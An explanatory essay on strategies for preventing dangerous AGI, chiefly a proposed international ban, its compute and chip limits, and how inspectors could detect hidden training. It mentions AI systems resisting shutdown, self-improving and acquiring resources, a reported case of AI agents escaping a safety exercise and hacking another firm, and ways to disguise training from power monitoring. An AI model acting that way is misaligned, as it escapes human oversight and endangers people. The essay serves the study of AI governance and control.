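# Four strategies for preventing dangerous artificial general intelligence: international prohibition, a defensive AGI, a network of AGIs, and human augmentation

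## Why making one AI safe is not enough, and where the four strategies come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at about human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most research on the dangers of such systems is about how to make a given system safe. A smaller literature is about how to keep a dangerous AI from appearing anywhere in the world. Four main strategies have come from this work. Governments could prohibit the technology in every country. The makers of a first trusted AGI could use it to stop others. Many AGIs of similar power could watch and restrain one another. Or people could raise their own cognitive abilities, by genetic, neural or computational means, to stay in control.

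The main worry behind all four strategies is loss of control. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and nobody yet has a method known to work on systems smarter than their makers. Daniel Dewey sketched how a mistake could become a catastrophe in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), a set of slides from the University of Oxford. In his scenario, someone accidentally misuses a system that is very good at inference and planning. The system acquires resources, improves itself and protects itself from shutdown, because those steps help with almost any goal. The side effects then spread across the world.

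The time available to react depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, a slow takeoff lasts years and a fast one months or even minutes. If researchers haven't solved the control problem before a fast takeoff begins, they will have very little time left to do so. But a fast takeoff may be impossible, since each round of self-improvement could yield less than the one before.

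Proposals to restrict AI often use two measures of computing power, training compute and H100-equivalents. Developers train a model by adjusting the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training runs on thousands of specialised AI chips, and an H100-equivalent is a unit of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed. Inspectors can count chips and estimate operations, but they can't directly measure a system's intelligence, so compute serves as a proxy. The relationship between compute and capability changes over time, because algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, steadily lowers the compute that a given capability requires.

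### The problem of other AIs

Suppose a laboratory solves alignment for its own system. Its competitors may not know the method, may not trust it, or may find it too expensive, in which case their systems stay as dangerous as before. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) organized their survey of the field, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, around this problem. They call a solution local if it makes one AI system safe. Examples are alignment and "boxing", which confines a system so that it can affect the outside world only through narrow channels. A global solution ensures that no AI system anywhere is dangerous. They found far fewer global proposals than local ones.

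Turchin and colleagues give two examples of how a local solution can become global: an international agreement could spread it, or the first safe AI could rise to sole global power. The second outcome would be a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level.

A safe design might also spread simply because people want it, which would solve much of the problem. Whether it does depends on how it compares with the most efficient systems that available technology allows. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, argues that if a design is both safe and as efficient as those systems, the most serious concerns go away however badly society coordinates. If safe designs cost more or do less, the resources people put into unsafe systems compound faster, and humans' share of total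 influence shrinks.

The essay estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply relative influence by 30 to 1,000 per decade through ordinary compound growth. In an economy that grows at 4 per cent a year, an investment that grows ten times as fast, at 40 per cent, multiplies its share by e^((0.40 − 0.04) × 10), or about 37, in ten years. The higher estimate uses the returns on other investments as its baseline instead of average growth. According to the essay, society has a good chance of handling a 10 per cent gap but is unlikely to handle a tenfold one. The model behind these numbers is deliberately crude, and the real gap for superhuman systems is unknown. Still, the model implies that the less productivity is lost by making AI safe, the less coordination the world needs.

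Even if an alignment method were free and perfect, a developer who adopted it could still align an AI with "a dangerous, egoistic goal", as Turchin and colleagues point out.

Competition makes disaster harder to avoid. In an essay series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes each developer by a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. Avoiding disaster means keeping the frontier inside the range. A cautious developer can do this itself, but every developer has a reason to take larger risks because it fears that a rival will gain power or market share. A careful developer also cannot count on a long lead. Turchin and colleagues note that two patent applications for the telephone arrived within three hours of each other on 14 February 1876. In 2019 they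 estimated very roughly that there were a hundred AI teams, with about ten companies doing most of the research.

### Ending the period of risk

The number of projects also matters because their risks compound. Dewey (2015) observed in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* that if each AI project carries some risk to humanity's survival, the chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. If each project carries an independent risk p, the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − p)^n. With p at 10 per cent, that chance is about 35 per cent after ten projects and half of one per cent after fifty. With a smaller p, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero as projects accumulate.

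The argument does assume that p stays roughly constant. If each project were half as risky as its predecessor, starting from 10 per cent, the chance of survival would never fall below about 81 per cent. So dangerous projects must stop, or the risk per project must fall towards zero quickly. Dewey gave a reason to doubt that it would fall unaided: control takes work beyond the mere development of AI, and many projects may be unable or unwilling to pay for it. Any strategy would also have to survive the arrival of governments, which might nationalise projects, regulate them or restrict them. Four classes of strategy seemed to Dewey plausible under these conditions:

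- **International coordination.** States act together to restrict or control dangerous projects.
- **A sovereign AI.** A superintelligent system acts independently on a global scale and ends the danger itself.
- **An AI-empowered project.** People keep the decisions in their own hands and use the capabilities of powerful AI to end the danger.
- **Another decisive technological advantage.** Some technology other than AI gives its owner enough power to stop dangerous projects. Turchin and colleagues mention nanotechnological weapons as a possible source of such power.

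According to Turchin and colleagues' summary, Dewey also distinguished two ways of using an AI's advantage. A proactive AI prevents the creation of other AIs, by pre-emptive war if necessary. A reactive AI lets them exist and limits the damage their takeoffs could do. Neither has to be able to improve itself, which is important because self-improving systems are the hardest to predict.

This was a more ambitious programme than Dewey had proposed a year earlier. In the 2014 slides, Dewey thought a complete solution was probably too hard to plan, given how little anyone knew about future AI, and recommended smaller steps to leave future people better informed about the risk and better able to coordinate.

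### Sorting strategies by the number of AIs

Each of Dewey's options concentrates the power to stop AI projects in a group of states, a machine or a technological leader. Turchin and colleagues widened the range of options by sorting strategies according to how many AI systems eventually exist.

| AIs that exist | What prevents a dangerous AI | Closest option in Dewey |
|---|---|---|
| None | A ban, or some other obstacle, keeps anyone from creating AGI | International coordination |
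| One | The first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of others | Sovereign AI, AI-empowered project |
| Many | AIs in balance with one another police any rogue system | None |
| Humans inside the system | Augmented people control the AI or form part of it | None |

These groups correspond to the four strategies of prohibition, defensive AGI, a network of AGIs, and human augmentation. The one-AI group includes the "AI Nanny", a limited AGI that would keep the world under control while people worked out how to build something better. The central analogy for the many-AI group is the immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit.

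People can only partly choose which group the world ends up in. The slower the takeoff, the more AIs reach a high level at about the same time, so a slow takeoff favours a network and a fast one favours a single dominant system. The outcome also depends on the number of competing teams and any upper limit on how intelligent one system can become.

The scheme's categories overlap. "Humans inside the system" doesn't specify a number of AIs, and an augmented population could live in a world with one AI or with thousands. In the peer reviews, which the journal published alongside the article, one reviewer complained that the top-level division "doesn't take much thinking about" and asked what would decide between the outcomes. In reply, Turchin and colleagues shifted the paper's focus from classification to which local solutions fit which global ones.

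They also ranked the outcomes a strategy might lead to, on five levels of safety:

1. **"Last man."** At least one human survives, perhaps as an upload (a computer simulation of that person's brain) or in a kind of zoo.
2. **"AI survivors."** A group of people survives and may partly rebuild civilisation, for instance because the AI halts or leaves Earth.
3. **"No AI."** No AI catastrophe happens because a ban holds, or because the technology never gets as far as AGI.
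4. **"Better now."** Civilisation continues in almost its present form and benefits from AI through cures for diseases, slower ageing and less crime. An AI Nanny probably plays some part.
5. **"Infinite good."** A benevolent superintelligence realises human values to a degree that people today cannot imagine.

Turchin and colleagues regard levels 3 to 5 as acceptable and levels 1 and 2 as unacceptable, but they reject a ban outright. They call a ban unethical, because humanity would lose the benefits of AI, and ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is intense. They think enforcing it would require an agency with the powers of a world government, and that states would agree to one only after a spectacular accident.

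They were also pessimistic about the other large-scale plans. They thought the world lacked the coordination to create an AI Nanny and the technology to upload human minds, and that a controllable self-improving AI would probably not be possible "in the next couple of decades". They preferred approaches that could start small. One was Comprehensive AI Services, the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of a superintelligence made up of many narrow tools with no goals of their own, some of which could watch for rogue AIs. Another was the "self-improving organisation", in which people and AI work together and improve the organisation; their main example was Google. They also listed research on models of human minds, cheap AI components with built-in safety measures, and AI safety as a commercial service, similar to antivirus software.

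They acknowledged a weakness in the plan they liked best. A tool becomes more efficient when it can act on its own, so a system of services might turn into dangerous agents or produce them. Their overall verdict also depends on a guess about time and on the assumption that the world's political structure will be about the same when superhuman AI arrives. They stated that assumption openly in response to another of the reviewer's objections.

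### How AI stands in December 2026

That guess now looks doubtful. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete, a measure its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models are rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. In METR's original chart, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold rise in a year. The November update added tasks that take humans far longer, and some capabilities still grow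 exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months, on an earlier set of tasks.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

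A larger doubt concerns work that no program can grade. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

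AI nevertheless does enough research work to change the pace of the field. METR studied the developer Anthropic for 11 weeks, and Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the result as a sign that full recursive self-improvement,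 in which AI systems build their own successors, may be less than a year away, though he allows that bottlenecks could still appear. AI's poor results on tasks that need judgement are a reason to expect such bottlenecks, since choosing what to research is one of those tasks.

This feedback explains why AGI matters to the case for prohibition, even though current ban proposals mostly target superintelligence. A 2025 draft international agreement targets it, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Many copies of an AGI could work without rest, doing the work of the people who would otherwise build superintelligence. A rule that applied only at the threshold of superintelligence might therefore take effect too late, especially in a fast takeoff, so its drafters have to set limits earlier. How much of the 2019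 objection still applies depends on where they set them. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's AI and its benefits in place, but the lower the limit, the more benefits would be lost.

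## What a ban would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the most detailed rules so far for halting AI development before it reaches superintelligence. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, drafted it. Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and the halt could last for decades. The treaty's fifteen articles borrow heavily from arms control. The team describes many of its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

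Under Article I, each state promises not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI), and to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. It also promises not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows how much further progress would produce one. This second promise extends the ban to general AI progress, which Scher and colleagues want to halt before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

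Article II defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so under the draft the parties presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. An accuser then has to prove only that a developer exceeded a limit, and most of the limits are numerical.

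### The limits on training

The treaty divides new training runs into three bands by the compute they use:

- **Up to 10^22 FLOP:** anyone may train a model without approval or oversight.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP:** the state must report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve and may monitor it.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** the treaty forbids the run, apart from specific exemptions.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the training a model receives after its main run on a large body of data. Any new training of a model that existed before the treaty also counts as post-training. The definition of a training run is deliberately broad and includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large automated searches for better settings. 8-bit operations count in full, so developers can't halve their total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

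Scher and colleagues set the upper limit slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for algorithmic progress. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Arms control treaties have also set caps below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The lower limit is practical because models trained with 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to use that much by accident.

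For a run in the middle band, the developer's state gives the treaty's technical body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then each approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. It can also exempt activities such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, in some cases above 10^24 FLOP.

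### Who could change the limits

Article III creates two institutions. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy and makes decisions by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body runs the system from day to day and proposes changes to the technical rules, which either Council member can veto. In an emergency, its Director-General can immediately change the compute limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

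Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the treaty. But either government could also use the rule to stop the Council from lowering the limits. The Council would have to lower them repeatedly to keep the ban equally strict, because any fixed limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve.

### Why the treaty also counts chips

Article V applies to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to locate all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities open to inspection. It would also have to update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might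 have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

The limit is 16 because so few chips would take a long time to complete a large training run. A run of C operations on N chips takes C / (N × R × u) seconds, where R is the peak speed of one chip and u is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. The treaty puts an H100's speed at 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, so they need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

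The same formula gives these times for larger clusters, if utilisation stays at 40 per cent:

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

A limit on training compute would therefore achieve little by itself. The owner of 10,000 unmonitored chips could break it in three days, probably before anyone noticed. With the limit on clusters, a violator has to wait years or assemble an illegal number of chips, which gives others something to look for. (How inspectors would look for hidden data centres is a separate problem.)

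Scher and colleagues' own estimate assumes that violators could compute faster. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. They conclude that people could reach the lower threshold on undeclared chips but would find the upper one "somewhat impractical".

The cluster limit is less effective at preventing illegal changes to existing models. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would exceed the 10^23 limit on post-training in about 73 days, so a group with a legal cluster could modify an existing model more than the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster limit might have to fall, perhaps to eight chips, which would double these times.

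Someone could also try to link many small clusters. The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections (more than 25 gigabits a second in total) or work together on a task over a network. It also restricts research into training a model across scattered sites.

### Restricted research

That rule is part of Article VIII, the most controversial part of the treaty. To slow algorithmic progress, the treaty restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on designing faster or more efficient AI chips and on improving how they are manufactured. A division of the technical body would classify each restricted topic as "controlled", meaning that states monitor the work, or "banned", in which case funding, teaching and publishing are prohibited as well as the research itself.

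Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to draw. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on machine translation, and a method invented for drug discovery might also improve a general model. The technical body would have to rule on such cases one at a time.

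Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they defend it only because they think it is necessary. Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private work. Whether that rule is constitutional remains unsettled. The Supreme Court might have decided the question in a 1979 case about a plan to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

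### Three other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed a shorter and in some ways stricter text two years earlier. It has the same upper limit, 10^24 FLOP, but states would start regulating developers at 10^21, a tenth of MIRI's lower threshold. The treaty forbids possessing and using models above the upper limit, as well as developing them. It also bans AGI and superintelligence by name, regardless of how much compute they took. States would review the limits at least once a year and negotiate later over an agency to enforce them. The limits are set in 32-bit operations, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and the treaty has no rule for converting between the formats.

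The two national bills of 2026 define superintelligence by what a system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the US bill on 23 September. Sanders had already cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked another company, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human thinking "across a broad range" of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

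The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports. The department would monitor leading models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

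The British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence without reference to human intelligence, as an AI that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert or neutralise the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI is a campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel brought the bill to Parliament in September as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law, and the government declined to support it (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The definition reflects Sobel's argument in PoliticsHome that such a system would be "a threat actor in its own right", not a weapon that a country could wield.

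Much of the bill deals with what it calls precursors, and there are three kinds:

- **Resources**, above all compute. Major suppliers would keep a register of their customers and report to the government.
- **Skills**, namely cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for instance by filtering training data.
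- **Accelerants**, above all automated AI research. Work towards AI that carries out a substantial part of AI research would be a crime if the AI shaped the goals or methods without a person's approval before each main stage.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly helped to develop a superintelligence could receive a life sentence. The same maximum sentence would apply to automated AI research and to work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The government could also order a developer to stop for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule.

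On paper, these provisions would restrict AI companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. Training a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at hacking, and the required precautions cover abilities gained in this way. Strictly applied, the skills provisions could stop most progress in general-purpose AI within Britain. They would not apply to activities carried out wholly abroad.

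### Compute or capability

Scher and colleagues define the ban's limits by compute, though they would prefer to define them by capability, since the danger comes from what an AI can do. They chose compute because developers can estimate it before training, whereas nobody can confidently predict what the finished model will be able to do. Numerical limits also leave less room for argument. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and so avoided having to agree on which weapons were too destructive.

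A compute limit can still forbid harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. A very large model for a harmless scientific purpose would exceed 10^24 FLOP, which is why the MIRI draft allows exemptions. The more dangerous error is to miss a capable model that needed little compute because it used a new algorithm or a different approach from today's. Some recent models also gain ability by doing more computation each time they answer a question, which a limit on training compute doesn't cover. The 10^24 threshold is based on a judgement about the algorithms of 2025, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need.

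A capability definition avoids these errors in principle, but it often applies too late. A developer may discover that a model is illegal only after building it, and a ban is of little use once a model that can defeat a government exists. Tests can also understate what a model can do. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting an old model could greatly improve its results, so a system might pass every safety test this year and count as dangerous the next.

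For these reasons a workable ban probably needs both a capability limit to state its purpose and a compute limit to give early warning. Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft combine the two. The British bill does so only partially, because it monitors compute but doesn't cap it. The American summary contains no compute limit. Until the new department wrote its rules, the pause would depend on what "advanced" AI means.

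### Whether today's models meet the American definition

Read literally, the American definition may already cover the leading models of late 2026. They write software, answer specialist questions and translate at least as well as most people, and those tasks span many fields. The summary doesn't specify a minimum number of fields or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. The definition also includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the standard, so a model might qualify because of abilities it would gain from extra tools or a little more training.

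On a stricter reading, "a broad range" means nearly everything people can do with their minds. Today's models don't meet that standard, because they still do badly at some work that requires judgement, such as designing AI evaluations for METR.

The rest of the bill favours the stricter reading. Sanders and Casar propose a temporary pause on advanced AI, followed by federal approval for systems that meet the rules, which would make little sense if the leading systems were already permanently banned. But a court or the new department would have to apply the definition as written, and much of the difficulty comes from the word "match". An AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is close to what Miotti and most researchers call AGI. In the Associated Press article that Fortune carried, superintelligence is a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", a narrower definition that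 would leave more of today's models legal.

### Models already above the limits

A compute limit cannot undo training that has already happened. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of many of these models, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run them. Miotti's ban on possession would require governments to find and delete all those copies. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them.

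The treaty therefore allows existing models to stay in use, including commercial services such as the current versions of ChatGPT, and limits only how far anyone may change them. For DeepSeek-V3, the 10^23 limit on post-training equals about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. Operators of existing services would have to switch off their chips only if inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing.

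This leniency depends on a judgment Scher and colleagues made in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if a model could do a substantial share of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

That warning has become more relevant since then, given METR's findings about AI-assisted research at Anthropic. If states adopted the draft now, models that already help build their successors would stay in service. Article VIII would forbid using them for banned research, but inspectors could enforce that only by examining what users ask the models to do, which is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

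## How a violation of a ban would be detected

Governments that signed a ban would want evidence that the other parties were complying. Gathering that evidence, called verification, would require inspectors to count the AI chips that factories make, locate the chips already sold, check what declared chips are being used for, search for undeclared sites, and watch the researchers who could improve AI. Articles VI, VII, IX and X of the MIRI draft cover verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a verification system only about as reliable as its weakest part, because a cheat needs to get past only one check.

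Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job by itself:

- security features inside AI chips, which record what the chips compute
- network taps, which copy some of the data that passes between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, along with repeat runs of some of the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
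- national intelligence agencies

The layers were designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The MIRI draft covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, and a cluster near that limit is far easier to hide.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, including a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The proposals overlap heavily, and seven call for on-site inspectors. Overall, they give more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones.

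### Counting new chips

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. With access from the companies and their host governments, inspectors could follow every chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. The MIRI draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

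A violator could steal chips in transit or build a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and expect this to remain true for some years. If simpler chips became good enough, a secret factory would be more feasible, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

### Finding the chips already sold

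The existing stock of chips is a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a guess, but it gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

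Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch looked only for large sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images, and the buildings it identified house just 15 per cent of the chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to locate the rest without new technology. Each country declares its data centres and the chips inside them, and inspectors count a random sample and install cameras. If an operator has removed 1 per cent of its declared chips, 300 random checks are enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

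A less intrusive method would have chips report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, but a cheat who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away. In May 2026 Rahman reported in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that current hardware still lacked the feature.

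Neither method helps with chips that a country leaves out of its first declaration. Inspectors would have to trace those chips through sales records or find the site that holds them.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Under the MIRI draft, chips that inspectors can't verify are shut down, and Article VII has inspectors check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But a shutdown stops those chips from running permitted services. Better monitoring would allow more of them to stay on.

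Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the most detail. In Baker and colleagues' design, a chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of the code and data behind each result. But the suspected cheat has the chip and plenty of time to attack it, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand this. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Replacing 4 million chips with safer ones at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

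External devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can examine them before installation. Inspectors could compare data from network taps with what the operator says it is running. They could also repeat random segments of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. However, capturing all the traffic between chips would require new networking hardware, and a cheating operator might be able to fake results that pass a partial check.

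Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a simpler method, which uses one power meter on a data centre's supply to detect training. During a training run, the chips all compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. The rhythm drifts as hardware slows down or overheats, so Kimpson and colleagues used a sonar technique that can track a tone whose frequency changes, even through noise.

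On simulated data, the technique caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. The only one that worked was drastically varying the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. But a day contains 288 such observations, and over a full day the technique still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent.

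The main weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre of this kind. The meter also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other computing work with a similar cycle would set it off.

### Searching for hidden sites

Satellites can look for large data centres without anyone's permission. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in a test on satellite images but missed all four below it. A cluster of 1,000 needs only the kind of chiller that hospitals and supermarkets have, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

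These results are for sites that nobody tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone did try, inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They note that their 10,000 figure is based on a single study of public images and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records could expose much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less power at night than by day. In one sample of larger buildings, only 0.8 per cent used power nearly as steadily as an AI cluster would, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, cut cannabis growers'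 electricity theft by over 80 per cent after it compared power flows at different points on its grid. Parshall estimates that a typical growing site used 20 to 40 kilowatts.

A careful cheat would put the chips behind the meter of a large electricity user. Parshall assumes that this user must consume at least five times as much power as the chips. On this assumption, about 235,000 sites in the United States could hide 16 chips, and fewer than 1,000 could hide 2,048. Only about fifty, all in heavy industries such as oil refining and steel, could hide 20,000.

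Inspectors could then visit possible hosts at random. If a training run uses k of N possible hosts and inspectors visit m of them, the chance that they miss every one is about (1 − m/N)^k. Parshall calculated how many visits would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years:

| Size of the run | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site |
|---|---|---|---|
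| 10^25 FLOP | 13 sites, 24,112 visits a year | 2 sites, 8,239 visits a year | 1 site, 329 visits a year |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 sites, 2,649 visits a year | 18 sites, 1,627 visits a year | 1 site, 329 visits a year |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 sites, 267 visits a year | 174 sites, 181 visits a year | 12 sites, 77 visits a year |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. If small clusters can also be hidden inside much larger hosts, the number of visits rises to about 40,000 a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 6,700 for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

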